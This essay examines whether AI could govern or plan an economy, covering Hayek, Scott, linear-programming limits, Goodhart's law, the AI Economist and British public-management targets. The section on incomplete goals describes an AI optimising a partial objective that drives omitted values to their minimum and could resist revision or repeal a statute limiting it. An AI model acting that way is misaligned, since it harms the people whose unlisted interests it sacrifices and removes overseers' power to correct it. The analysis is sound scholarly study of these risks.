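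Hayek shifted the dispute from calculation to knowledge. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he pointed out that an economy depends on countless facts about particular times and places, such as which ship is about to sail half empty or which machine is idle. Statistics average these details away. In his best-known example, a source of tin dries up or somebody finds a new use for the metal. The price rises, and tin users all over the world start to use less of it without having to know why.

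This closely resembles Scott's argument. The economist Brad DeLong, in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots* (1999), complained that Scott had made the Austrian economists' case against planning but was reluctant to admit it. Scott had good reason not to align himself with them, though. A price is itself a drastic simplification, and he argued that a commercial owner would have managed the German forests in almost the same way as the state. Prices, like cost-benefit analysis, also reflect what people want only to the extent that they can pay for it.

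### Can a computer do the planning?

Lange came to think that computers had settled the matter. In a 1967 essay, he suggested putting the economy's equations on a computer and getting the answer in less than a second. A suitable technique, linear programming, already existed. It finds the best plan when inputs and outputs rise in proportion to each other. Its Soviet pioneer, Leonid Kantorovich, imagined using it for the whole national economy as well as for single factories, according to the historical study *Programming the USSR*. George Dantzig invented the simplex method for solving such problems while working for the US Air Force. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Discover the Optimal Way to Optimize* (2025) describes it as still among the most widely used tools for complicated supply-chain decisions.

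The statistician Cosma Shalizi asked how long the national calculation would take even if the planners had perfect data. In *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), he took the best guarantee then available for linear programming, under which the number of arithmetic steps grows in proportion to

(m + n)^1.5 × n^2 × log(1/ε)

where n is the number of quantities to choose, m is the number of constraints and ε is the error that the planners will accept. If m grows in step with n, the work grows as n^3.5. A problem a thousand times larger therefore takes about 30 billion times as long.

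The Soviet economy had about 12 million distinct products in 1983. Good commercial software in 2012 could solve a problem with that many variables in a few minutes, and Shalizi generously assumed one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to somebody in Moscow, so planners have to treat coats in the two cities as different goods. With only a thousand locations, there are 12 billion variables, and the solution time rises from one second to roughly a thousand years. Accepting an error of 1% instead of 0.1% would save only a third of that time, because the time depends on the logarithm of the error. Setting prices by trial and error, as Lange proposed, doesn't avoid the difficulty, because as far as anyone knew in 2012, computing the best prices was as hard as computing the best plan.

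Fixed costs make the problem harder. An airline must pay most of the cost of a flight before anyone boards, so the total does not rise in proportion to the number of passengers. Shalizi points out that no general-purpose method solves such problems well.

The estimate of a thousand years now looks too high. Martin Grötschel, an expert in optimisation, found that better algorithms and faster computers had cut the time needed to solve a production-planning model from 82 years in 1988 to about a minute in 2003. In 2019 Michael Cohen, Yin Tat Lee and Zhao Song published a method whose computing time grows roughly as n^2.4. If it could also solve the 12-million-variable problem in one second, the thousand years would shrink to about six months, though that speed is very optimistic for a method designed to prove a theoretical result. The computer scientist Paul Cockshott thinks the task was always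 easier than Shalizi claimed, because each product needs only a few of the others as inputs, but Shalizi disagrees.

More recently, OpenAI announced solutions to what the mathematician Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimisation in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. One is a "strongly polynomial" algorithm for linear programming, meaning that the number of steps depends on the number of variables and constraints, but not on how many digits the numbers have. It is a major result, but it doesn't solve the planners' problem, which was the number of variables. Speed on ordinary problems wasn't the obstacle either, since Huiberts told Quanta Magazine in 2025 that nobody had ever seen the simplex method run slowly.

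Computing time will probably keep falling, so Shalizi's other requirements for central planning make a more durable case against it. Before any algorithm can start, somebody has to supply accurate information about every resource and every method of production, and factory managers have reasons to lie about both. Shalizi knows of no good mathematical remedy for that. Somebody also has to decide how many nappies are worth one bed sheet, and a faster computer won't help with that choice between values.

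### What machine learning changes

The officials Scott describes used crude categories partly because clerks could not have handled more detailed ones. A machine-learning system can process letters, payment records and telephone calls without first sorting them into a few categories, and it can find patterns that nobody defined in advance. If such a system can govern people as they are, the state may no longer need to make them more uniform.

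Several scholars who worry about AI in government accept much of this. The political scientist Henry Farrell and the sociologist Marion Fourcade call the use of machine learning to organise social life "high-tech modernism". Their paper *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* (2023) observes that it discards much less information than the old bureaucracies did. Netflix, for example, sorts viewers into more than two thousand "microcommunities" and moves them as their tastes change. *Learning Like a State*, by Fourcade and Gordon, says that governments no longer need to simplify society to make it legible, because the categories now emerge from the data. *Artificial intelligence and the state*, by Törnberg, Söderström and colleagues (2025), describes the same change as a move from variables to patterns, from rules to associations and from surveys to sensors.

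Language models may extend this to things that are hard to express as numbers. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* (Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "thin" descriptions, such as gross domestic product, from "thick" ones, which explain what an action means to the people involved. A thin description of a house purchase records a large payment, while a thick one might explain why a family chose to make its home there. Until recently only people could write and interpret thick descriptions, so large institutions could not use them in bulk. Kommers and colleagues think language models can at least partly automate this work. The benefits office could invite every claimant to explain her circumstances in her own words, then search the answers for others who depend on a relative's van. Using language models this way is still a proposal, and the paper lists preserving context and allowing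 for several interpretations among the remaining challenges.

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig apply a similar argument to Hayek. They argue that decisions have often stayed with the person on the spot because local knowledge was hard to record and nobody at the centre could have processed it all. AI may loosen both limits, which could move control towards the centre. Farrell and Shalizi, who are otherwise sceptical of grand claims about AI, agree that language models could do a remarkable amount to connect information a large organisation already holds. In a 2026 paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they imagine combining old paperwork from a field office in Nebraska with statistics from Florida and national data from Washington.

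### What still gets lost

Even a more detailed summary of a society leaves things out. *Markets, Bureaucracy, Democracy, ... AI?* (Farrell, 2025) treats prices, official categories, elections and AI models as different ways of compressing a society into something people can act on, all of which lose information. AI models tend to lose unusual cases. Farrell and Shalizi explain that training a statistical model to perform well on average means accepting worse results in rare situations, and that the model may give no sign that a situation is rare.

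Suppose that 99,000 of the benefits office's claims are ordinary and 1,000 come from people whose irregular lives fit the forms poorly, such as the egg seller. One version of the system gets 2% of the ordinary claims and 10% of the irregular ones wrong, which makes 2,080 mistakes. Another gets 1% of the ordinary claims and 60% of the irregular ones wrong, which makes 1,590. If the office wants the fewest mistakes, it will choose the second, even though that version gets most of the irregular claims wrong. A better model might improve on both. Its designers could also give irregular claims extra weight, but they would first have to know which claims were irregular.

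Human officials also get unusual cases wrong, but they can learn from them on the spot. Farrell and Shalizi quote the computer scientists Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein, who argued in 2019 that an official uses a novel case to refine their understanding of a policy, whereas an algorithm applies the boundary it learned in training. The difference is smaller now that language models can read a claimant's explanation, but a model that handles one odd claim well does not usually use it in deciding the next claim unless somebody updates the model. Farrell and Shalizi also cite the political scientist Daniel Berliner, who sees a similar weakness in automated summaries of public comments, which are good at showing what many people have said but may miss a single letter describing a problem nobody had thought of.

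Collecting a great deal of data doesn't guarantee an accurate picture of people. *James C. Scott, Legibility, and the Omnipresence of Tech* (Rinehart, 2024) cites a 2019 Pew Research Center survey about the interest categories that Facebook used for advertising. Only 13% of users thought their categories described them very accurately, while 46% thought them somewhat accurate, 27% felt misrepresented, and 11% had no categories. Those systems are old by now, and a mistaken advertisement does little harm, but a government could do a lot of harm if it misjudged even a tenth as many people when deciding their benefits.

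### How people react to measurement

People often change their behaviour when someone counts them. Farrell and Fourcade draw on the philosopher Ian Hacking, who called classifications of people "interactive" because people who know how they are described may grow into the description or fight it. The 2024 essay *Seeing Like a Data Structure* mentions restaurants that have named themselves "Thai Food Near Me" to suit map searches, and Amazon drivers who hang smartphones in trees to trick the company's software. A model trained on last year's data therefore describes how people behaved before they adapted to it.

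Fear distorts the data more seriously. Farrell cites research that found China's AI surveillance was poor at predicting political trouble without information from other sources. Citizens censor themselves, so the government's data are worst on political trouble, the subject it cares about most. More cameras would not solve this and might make people censor themselves more. A benefits system could have the same problem on a smaller scale if claimants stopped mentioning anything that might count against them.

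People can correct a classification only if they know about it. American lenders once refused loans in whole neighbourhoods, mostly poor and Black ones, a practice critics called redlining. It was unjust, but anybody who looked at a map could see it. Farrell and Fourcade argue that individual credit scores made unfair lending harder to recognise and to oppose collectively. Machine learning then added signals as obscure as the average charge in a borrower's phone battery. A borrower who doesn't know that the battery matters can't tell the lender it is a bad measure, so the lender loses a chance to find out.

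### Knowledge that comes from doing

Scott's claims about mētis need more revision than his claims about simplification. Machine learning works well for many skills that nobody can fully explain, such as recognising a face or imitating a musician's style, because it learns from examples. A central system may therefore now be able to acquire a skill that experts can't write down.

An AI system trained on caseworkers' decisions picks up some of their judgement, but if the office then dismisses the caseworkers, it stops producing new examples, even though employers, families and rents keep changing. An automated office might do well for years on the experience of people who no longer worked there, just as the first spruces grew well on soil that the mixed forest had left behind. Nobody has shown that this happens, and the office could guard against it by keeping some experienced staff at work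 on ordinary claims, but paying them would conflict with a goal of minimising the cost per claim.

Other knowledge does not exist until people try something. Shalizi notes that when people choose a plan, they are guessing both what they will want and what the plan will do, so they may be unhappy even with exactly what they voted for. A claimant may not know whether she minds dealing with a screen until she has to explain a family illness to one. An AI system could ask her afterwards, but it could not have found the answer in the data beforehand.

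### The cost of knowing more

The machine-learning reply to Scott depends on collecting more information. To find out about the brother's van without asking the egg seller, the benefits office would need access to her messages, bank account or phone location. The old form, with its few boxes, treated her crudely but left most of her life private.

This burden does not fall equally. Fourcade and Gordon point out that states produce especially detailed data about people under their care or scrutiny, such as children, prisoners, foreigners and the poor. They also warn that holding a government to account for its decisions is different from holding it to account for the data it collects. A court might find that the data justified every refusal of benefits without asking why the benefits office had people's phone records.

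### Where central plans work

Most of Scott's examples were failures, and some reviewers thought this made his case look stronger than it was. The political scientist David Laitin criticised his evidence as selective, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein questioned how far his argument against planning went. Russell Hardin, another political scientist, thought that collective farms failed because their workers had too little incentive, rather than because planners ignored local knowledge, in which case better information would not have saved them.

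Scott accepts that central direction can be the best way to control epidemics, prevent floods or plan a transport network. He also found that Soviet collective farms were reasonably good at growing wheat, while households grew most of the fruit and vegetables on tiny private plots. Wheat needs little attention before harvest and keeps well afterwards, whereas raspberries need pruning and several pickings, and can spoil within hours.

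Some central plans have worked well, such as those for sewers and vaccines. The World Health Organization declared in 1980 that smallpox had been eradicated. Almost everyone had wanted to get rid of it, and doctors could check whether they had succeeded. But even this campaign depended on local knowledge. It began with mass vaccination and made faster progress once teams concentrated on finding each outbreak and vaccinating the people around it. To do this, they needed villagers to tell them who was ill.

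Better AI would be most useful against mistakes like the groundnut scheme in Tanganyika, the colonial name for mainland Tanzania. After the Second World War, the colonial state and a subsidiary of Unilever planned to clear 3 million acres of bush to grow peanuts. They relied on general figures for tractors and fertiliser, allowed nine weeks for inspecting the land, much of it from the air, and ran no trials. The soil was clay that compacted in the dry season, and the rainfall was irregular. By the time they abandoned the scheme in 1950, according to Scott, it had grown fewer peanuts than had been sown. Satellite images, soil data and a competent model would probably have exposed these problems before the planners bought any equipment.

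AI has therefore weakened Scott's claim that a central authority must rely on crude categories, and it has left fewer skills that only local people can have. It would have helped less in the German forests, where the damage took most of a century to appear in the data. In Tanzania it might have made no difference, because officials could have learned from the farmers that a site had no water, but moved people there anyway.

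Scott's third and fourth conditions are a state that is ready to use force and a society too weak to resist it. Both concern power, so no improvement in prediction would remove them. An AI system with final authority would come close to meeting both if it could enforce its plans and nobody else could stop them. Even if it knew a great deal about the egg seller's van, it could wrongly conclude that her brother had repaired it, and she would still need a way to make the office change its decision.

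## Can what a society values be written as a goal to maximise?

Even a benefits office that knew all about the egg seller's van would need a goal to decide what to do with the information. Its present goal, a low cost per claim, is a poor proxy for good administration. A supporter of AI government can admit this and offer to write a better one. How much a new goal would help depends on what happens when a goal is slightly wrong, and on whether a completely right one exists.

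### Goodhart's law

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once a government relies on them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Hospitals with waiting-time targets, for example, may shorten the recorded wait without treating anyone sooner.

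Goodhart's law in this form means only that the measure becomes uninformative. The machine-learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein proposes a stronger version in *Jascha's blog*, in which people who optimise a proxy effectively enough end up with much less of what they wanted than if they had done nothing. He bases it on overfitting, a familiar problem in machine learning. As a model trains on a set of examples, it usually gets better at new examples too, but with more training it may keep improving on the examples it has seen while getting worse at new ones. Similarly, a school trying to raise its test scores may begin by teaching more and end by drilling pupils on old papers.

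Optimising a proxy isn't always worse than not optimising at all. *Constructing Goodhart*, a post on an online forum, points out that it is surprisingly hard to build a simple model in which optimising a nearly correct proxy is worse. Suppose the benefits office tests thousands of draft claim forms, and each form's score is its true quality plus a random error unrelated to quality. A better form is still more likely to get a high score, so picking from the top scorers can't do worse, on average, than picking at random.

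Picking only the highest-scoring forms can still do worse than picking less selectively. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proved that this depends on how common very large errors are. If the errors follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, huge ones are so rare that higher scores continue to indicate better forms even when the scores are very high. Under a power law, huge errors are far more common, and the very highest scores may come mainly from luck. Among the top forms, a higher score can then go with lower quality. The paper suggests a rough rule for such cases. If score and quality have a correlation of 0.9 across all the forms, selecting fewer than the top 49% may be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the same is true of selecting fewer than the top 14%.

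They also describe a case in which optimisation does unlimited harm. This can happen only if the likely size of the error in an option's score depends on how good the option is, so that bad options are the most likely to score very high. The confusing form that drives away claimants with complicated cases is a small-scale example, because the fault that makes it a bad form also gives it a good score on cost per claim.

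### What an incomplete goal leaves out

A goal can also be wrong because it omits something. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who values several features of the world and an AI whose objective includes only some of them. The person always prefers more of each feature, but resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. The AI keeps raising its score as far as the resources allow.

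Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first proved that if this process settles, every omitted feature ends at its lowest possible level. If any of them could fall further, the AI could cut it and use the freed resources to raise its score.

That might be acceptable, but the paper's main theorem gives two conditions under which it is not. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction eventually makes it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, the set of possible states with at least a given utility must be compact, which here means closed and bounded.) The second is that at least one omitted feature can fall low enough. When both hold, the AI will eventually push the person below any level of well-being you name, and a better search method won't help.

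Suppose the benefits office divides 100 staff hours between deciding claims quickly (x hours) and holding careful hearings (y hours). The true value of its work is √x + √y, so each extra hour spent on a task adds less than the one before. The AI's objective includes only the speed term, √x.

| Hours on speed (x) | Hours on hearings (y) | Speed score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 4.5 | 13.4 |
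| 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 8.9 | 13.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The office starts with 20 hours on speed, which is too few, so the AI's first changes are good. Moving the first hour from hearings to speed adds 0.11 through faster decisions and loses only 0.06. A manager who saw both the score and the service improve over the first thirty hours moved would have good reason to trust the objective, even though moving the last hour adds 0.05 and loses 1.

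The true value stops falling at 10 because the office can't hold fewer than zero hours of hearings, which is why the theorem needs a condition on how low an omitted feature can go. A statute that guaranteed 20 hours of hearings would leave the public as well off as at the start, and one that guaranteed 30 would leave it better off, at 13.8. Other things an office might neglect, such as the debts of families waiting for money, can get worse for much longer before they reach any limit.

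The model is very abstract. NeurIPS's summary of the reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) records a concern about how far the results apply to current real-world settings. Real offices also run out of time, money or public patience before they push a target to its limit. But the theorem explains why early success is weak evidence that a goal is a good one, particularly when the system pursuing it is about to become much more powerful.

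One remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell considered is for the AI to leave every omitted feature exactly as it found it, so that a higher score always means a better result. This is hard to arrange when nobody has a list of the omitted features. It would also rule out the office's useful reform, because all 100 hours are already in use and the first thirty have to come from hearings.

A more promising remedy is for people to revise the objective as conditions change. At the start, an extra hour on speed is worth twice as much as an hour of hearings, so the office rewards speed. It stops when the two become equally valuable, at 50 hours each. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that regular revision can guarantee improvement if the AI wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and doesn't interfere with the revisions. If it might destroy things for a negligible gain in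 its score, the only safe choice in their model is to switch it off at once.

The person in this model has one true utility function. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave combining several people's preferences to future work, but a government cannot put it off.

### The AI Economist

The best-known attempt to have AI design a government policy required researchers to choose a goal for a simulated society. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) describes a world in which four or ten AI agents gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for coins. Some agents earn up to three times as much per house as others. Each agent learns by trial and error to earn coins without working too hard. Another AI, the planner, sets the tax rate for each of seven income brackets at the start of every simulated year, and the revenue is shared equally among the agents. The planner also learns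 by trial and error, while the agents adapt to its taxes.

The planner's main benchmark was a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which calculates the best tax rates from the distribution of income and from how much people's incomes change when their tax rates change. In a simple economy with a single round of decisions, where the formula's assumptions hold, the planner learned nearly the same tax rates as the formula. In the house-building world, the planner's score for balancing equality with productivity was 12% higher than the formula's with four agents, and 8.6% higher with ten.

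Part of the reason is that the formula treats people's decisions as independent. In the simulation, a higher tax on the best builder led that agent to buy less wood and stone, which lowered prices and hurt the poorest agents, who sold those materials. High earners also learned to shift income between years to reduce their tax, but the planner still did better than the formula.

Zheng and colleagues say their results are not ready for use as real policy. The simulation has at most ten traders, all rational, and is not grounded in real economic data. The researchers also could not intuitively explain the taxes the planner chose. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues note in *Deep mechanism design* (2025), a review of this kind of research, that the planner's marginal rates exceeded 50% at every income and reached 80% on lower incomes, which voters would be unlikely to accept.

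Later systems use language models to design the taxes, with mixed results. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports a better social outcome than the Saez method in its simulation. In *LLM Economist* (2025), the AI's taxes raised simulated welfare by 93% over the existing American tax schedule, but a version of the Saez method raised it by 114%.

### What the score rewards

To calculate the AI Economist's score for balancing equality with productivity, Zheng and colleagues multiplied the two together. Productivity is the total number of coins. Equality is based on the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, and runs from 0, when one agent has everything, to 1, when all have the same. The product looks like a fair compromise between left and right. But with four agents, the definitions multiply out to

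score = 2a + (4/3)b + (2/3)c + 0d

where a is the number of coins the poorest agent has, b and c are the next two, and d is the richest. If the four have 10, 20, 30 and 40 coins, the score is 66.7. If the richest has 400 coins instead of 40, it is still 66.7. With more agents the weights fall in equal steps from the poorest to the richest, whose coins always count for nothing.

Many people could defend this score, since it makes the planner focus on those who have least. A libertarian would object that it values the best builder's earnings only as a source of revenue for others. A socialist might object that it gives no weight to a gap of 390 coins, which would let one agent dominate the rest. It also leaves out how hard anybody works. These objections are political, and a planner that was better at maximising the score would not resolve them.

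The choice of score also affects the results. Zheng and colleagues tried an average of the agents' well-being as well, which subtracted for labour and gave extra weight to agents with low incomes. The Saez taxes always beat the American ones on this measure, but the American taxes often did better on equality times productivity, especially with ten agents. A government would have to choose a measure before it could decide which taxes were better. Tacchetti and colleagues recognise this problem, and ask which policy a system should adopt when the people affected disagree. Even if citizens vote on the goal, somebody has to decide who can vote and how to count the votes.

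### Values without a common scale

Isaiah Berlin doubted that there is a right way to weight a society's values against each other. He thought that liberty, equality, justice and mercy are all genuine values, that more of one can mean less of another, and that even a wise government with perfect information would have to sacrifice something that matters.

Conflict alone doesn't prove Berlin's point. Speed and hearings conflict in the benefits office, yet √x + √y puts both on one scale and has a clear maximum. The philosopher Ruth Chang has developed an argument that goes further. Suppose plan A pays people faster, plan B gives them more careful hearings, and neither seems better overall. If A and B were exactly equal, making A's payments arrive an hour sooner would make it better than B. But most people who couldn't choose before would still be unable to choose. So A and B were not equal,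 even though neither was better. Two numbers can't be related in this way, because if they aren't equal, one is larger.

Chang describes such options as "on a par". In her view, they are still comparable, and people can reasonably commit to one, but no score could have determined which one.

A sceptic can answer that one plan is better and we just don't know which, or that "better" is a vague word. If the problem is ignorance, a superintelligent system might remove it. Chang replies that someone who has just tasted a cup of coffee and a cup of tea has all the relevant information, and may still find that neither tastes better and that a slightly more fragrant coffee wouldn't taste better than the tea either. Philosophers still disagree about this, so it would be rash to rest the case against AI government on it alone.

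Economists reply, more practically, that governments have to choose anyway. A ministry that pays £2 million for a safer junction, expecting to prevent one death, but refuses to pay £3 million for another has limited what it will pay to save a life. But those limits describe what the ministry decided. Another ministry could decide differently without making a mistake, and neither could discover the correct price by studying its own past choices.

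An optimiser could also avoid weights by discarding only those plans that are worse than another plan in one respect and no better in any other. In the benefits office, it would discard every plan that wastes staff time. But it would keep every plan that uses all 100 hours, from no hearings to nothing but hearings, so the political question of how much time to give to hearings would remain entirely open.

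### Combining rankings

Even if every citizen can rank the options without difficulty, a government still has to combine their rankings into one. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, when there are three or more options, no rule for doing this meets all four of the conditions he set for a satisfactory one. The rule should work whatever rankings people have. If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking should place that option higher. The collective order of any two options should depend only on how people rank those two. And no single person should always get their way.

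Majority voting shows what can go wrong. Imagine three citizens deciding how the benefits office should use a saving of £1 million:

- Ana prefers faster payments, then longer hearings, then lower taxes.
- Ben prefers longer hearings, then lower taxes, then faster payments.
- Cara prefers lower taxes, then faster payments, then longer hearings.

Three voters might prefer, by two votes to one in each case, faster payments to longer hearings, longer hearings to lower taxes, and lower taxes to faster payments. These majority preferences form a cycle, so no option ranks first for an optimiser to pursue. A points system avoids such cycles, but the order of two options can change when a voter moves a third option in their ranking.

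Arrow's theorem applies only to rankings. An AI system could avoid it by measuring how strongly people feel, but comparing the strength of Ana's feelings with Ben's again requires a common scale, this time between people. Parliaments are subject to the theorem too, so it gives no reason to prefer them to machines. But any system set to maximise "what society wants" must depend on somebody's decision about which of the theorem's reasonable conditions to give up.

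### Adding what is missing

People who build optimisers usually reply that all these failures can be fixed by adding to the objective whatever people care about that it leaves out, such as hearings, dignity or privacy.

In the worked example, adding the new term succeeds completely, because an AI that maximises √x + √y will stop at 50 hours. In a real office, the new term would need its own measure, which would be another proxy. If the system gets credit for minutes spent in hearings, it can schedule long hearings at which nobody listens. Sohl-Dickstein recommends a technique from machine learning called early stopping, in which engineers watch a separate measure that the system isn't optimising and stop when it starts to get worse. The office could survey claimants independently and stop pushing for speed when their answers got worse, but this works only while the survey stays out of the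 objective.

Additions can also do harm when they reward a means as though it were an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves this for a simple case. A system earns a large reward, M, for reaching its real goal, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can reach the goal again. If someone mistakenly gives it a reward of M/20 for each moment it spends at a useful intermediate step, it earns the most by staying at that step for ever. An employment service might make the same mistake if it earned 100 points for finding someone a job and 5 for every week they spent on a training course, because a course lasting more than twenty weeks would earn more points than the job.

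The list of things to add may also be endless. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI's objective to a contract. No contract can cover every eventuality, but contracts still work because courts and customs supply the missing terms. This is less of a problem for AI than it was in 2018, because modern language models learn a good deal about what people leave unsaid from training on human writing. A capable model could probably infer that the office doesn't want a form that frightens claimants away. It would have much more trouble with a missing term that Ana and Ben disagree about.

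A more sophisticated reply is to keep the system uncertain about its goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that a machine unsure of what people want has a reason to ask them and to let them correct it. Uncertainty makes the system more cautious even if it never asks. Suppose the AI in the benefits office is sure that speed matters but gives hearings only a 50% chance of mattering. The best plan on average is then to spend 80 hours on speed and 20 on hearings, which has a true value of 13.4. If the AI were certain that hearings were worthless, the true value would be 10. If it gives hearings a 10% chance of mattering, it leaves them one hour, and the true value is 10.9. The protection a value gets depends on how likely the system thinks it is to matter, and a value that never occurred to the system or its designers gets no protection.

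Treating the weights as uncertain is a good approach when there are true weights to find. If Ana and Ben simply want different things, or two plans are on a par, there are no true weights, however many questions the system asks.

### Legitimacy as a limit

A very powerful system might try to overcome these problems by predicting everything, including how people will react to it. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that this would fail. They call a system "solipsistic" if its designers treated the rest of the world as a fixed environment, even though it contains people, institutions and other machines that adapt.

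Suppose the office learns that false claims often lack a telephone number and starts rejecting claims without one. Fraudsters then add a number, but the rule still rejects honest people who have no telephone. Trivedi and colleagues give conditions under which the harm from such reactions outweighs the direct gain, so that a system improves on past data but gets worse in use. If people react only slightly, the loss may stay small. But a more capable system gives people stronger reasons to adapt, and trying to predict how they will respond to its predictions leads to an endless regress.

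They then argue that even perfect prediction would not be enough. In their view, the requirements of legitimacy are "feasibility bounds on admissible solutions", which a system may not weigh against efficiency as it would a preference. If the office's objective includes a penalty of £500 for refusing a claim without a hearing, the system will skip the hearing whenever doing so saves more than £500. If the right to a hearing is instead a limit, the system must reject every plan that violates it, however much the plan would save.

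Engineers can accept that much, since optimisers always work within limits, and the statute guaranteeing 30 hours of hearings was one. But Trivedi and colleagues want more than a minimum number of hours. Open procedures let people contribute information only they have, challenge the outcome and demand reasons. If the system correctly predicted that the egg seller would lose her hearing and cancelled it, the decision would be the same, but she would have had no part in it.

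They also warn that an optimiser may change what people want. Claimants who have never had a hearing may stop expecting one and report that they are satisfied, so adding their satisfaction to the objective would reward the office for lowering their expectations.

This is a philosophical argument, not an experimental finding, and it is too strict if it means that legitimacy can never give way to efficiency. Legal systems decide many small disputes on paper because a full hearing for everyone would delay them all, and whoever decides which disputes get a hearing has to weigh fairness against speed. A more defensible version is that the people who live under the limits should be able to debate and change them, and that the optimiser should not. The AI cannot cut the office's 30 hours of hearings as long as only Parliament can amend the statute, but an AI with final authority could repeal the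 statute as soon as it prevented a better score.

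## What happened when governments made efficiency the goal?

Governments have set their officials narrow efficiency goals for more than forty years. From the late 1970s, Britain, Australia, New Zealand and many other rich countries adopted business methods known as New Public Management. Ministers gave managers measurable targets, linked rewards to results, split large departments into smaller units and contracted out services. Supporters described these methods as politically neutral, since a government that wanted fairer services instead of cheaper ones would only need to change the targets.

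Christopher Hood, a scholar of public administration who helped name the movement, doubted this. In *All Seasons?* (1991), he divided the ordinary values of good administration into three families. Thrift means matching resources to a defined task, and an organisation that lacks it wastes money. Fairness includes honesty and proper procedure, and without it officials become biased or abuse their power. Resilience is the ability to keep working in bad conditions and to learn from mistakes, and a service without it eventually breaks down.

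Hood argued that each family calls for a different kind of organisation. Thrift is easiest to pursue with a single fixed goal, measured outputs and very little slack. Fairness needs rules about how staff do the work, as well as outsiders who can inspect it. Resilience needs plenty of slack, and staff who share information freely and can admit errors. If the benefits office splits into teams and judges each on its own cost per claim, a team that finds a fault in the claim form has no reason to spend an afternoon warning the others.

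Hood concluded that one design can often serve two of the families, but that serving all three is hard and probably impossible to do throughout an organisation. He offered this as a hypothesis and called for research to test it. If he is right, adding a fairness target to a system built for thrift may achieve little, because the staff and procedures that fairness depends on are already gone.

### Thirty years of British reform

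In *A Government that Worked Better and Cost Less?*, Hood and Dixon (2015) studied British central government over roughly three decades to 2010, a period when it was among the world's keenest reformers. They measured cost by the running costs of civil departments, which exclude the benefits and grants that departments pay out. They measured quality by counting complaints to ombudsmen and applications for judicial review, in which a court examines whether an official decision was lawful. They reasoned that careless or inconsistent casework would lead to more of both.

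The UK civil service lost a third of its staff, but its running costs rose by about two-fifths after inflation, according to Hood and Dixon's summary. The total pay bill stayed about the same, so pay per civil servant rose by roughly half, and the growth in running costs came from other items such as consultants and IT. Much of that growth happened during Margaret Thatcher's drive against bureaucracy. Civil Service World's *Coalition cuts unprecedented* (2012) gives a rise of 47% between 1980–81 and 1992–93. Costs fell only under her successor, John Major, by about 6%. Complaints rose sharply, and legal challenges roughly doubled between the 1980s and the 1990s.

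In *The New Public Management*, the historian Pemberton (2017) quotes the book's verdict that government "cost a bit more and worked a bit worse". The evidence that it worked worse is weaker. Complaining became easier over the period, and the number of challenges that succeeded, or at least got past the first stage, rose much less than the total. A project summary from the University of Oxford also reports that public satisfaction and trust did not collapse. The cost figures have problems too, because departments kept changing what they counted as administration. In one year in the 2000s they reclassified 15 to 20% of civil servants, so later figures are not comparable with earlier ones.

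A more basic problem is that Hood and Dixon did not measure output per pound, so their results can't establish whether government became more efficient. An office that spends two-fifths more but decides twice as many claims has become more efficient in the auditor's sense. They also could not compare Britain with how it would have fared without the reforms. Their results do show that the promised savings failed to appear. Those savings could never have been very large, because administration was only about 3% of public spending, and cutting it by a third would have reduced the total by about 1%.

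### Hospital targets

A better test came when England adopted strict hospital targets and Scotland did not. In 2000, the English government ordered that by March 2001 nobody should wait more than 18 months for a planned hospital admission. It lowered the limit in steps to six months by the end of 2005. Under this regime, which critics called "targets and terror", managers who missed the targets could lose their jobs, and successful ones got more freedom to run their hospitals.

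*Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) compared how waits changed in England and Scotland and attributed the difference to the targets. It estimated that the targets cut the average wait by 13 days and the 90th-percentile wait, which only one patient in ten exceeded, by 55 days. Most of this difference arose because Scottish waits got longer while English waits held steady or fell slightly. The estimate therefore assumes that English waits would also have lengthened without the targets, which is plausible because waits lengthened in Wales and Northern Ireland too.

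Hospitals did not appear to achieve this by neglecting other patients. Planned admissions rose by 11% relative to Scotland, with no fall in emergency admissions. The death rate within 30 days of admission fell by 0.33 percentage points relative to Scotland, and the death rate after a heart attack fell by 2.1 points. But hospitals did manipulate the waiting lists to some extent. They could suspend patients, which paused their recorded waiting time, or remove them altogether. A hospital under heavy pressure from the targets admitted about 400 more patients a quarter than one under light pressure, but it also suspended about 70 more and removed about 180 more. Propper and colleagues found no sign that this harmed patients, though they could not tell what happened to people who left the list without treatment.

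*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) found that some ambulance services gamed a government target to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Some services had managed only 40% in 1999–2000, but after the target began to count towards their public ratings, even the worst reached nearly 70%. Inspectors then found that a third of services had "corrected" their response times. In accurate records, the number of arrivals should fall fairly smoothly as response times get longer, but some services reported a spike just under eight minutes and hardly any arrivals just over.

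Emergency departments had to deal with patients within four hours. Some kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until they were confident of meeting the limit, which left fewer ambulances for other emergencies. In 2004–05, official figures showed that 96% of patients were dealt with within four hours, but only 77% of patients surveyed said they had been. One hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, 25 patients lost their sight over two years.

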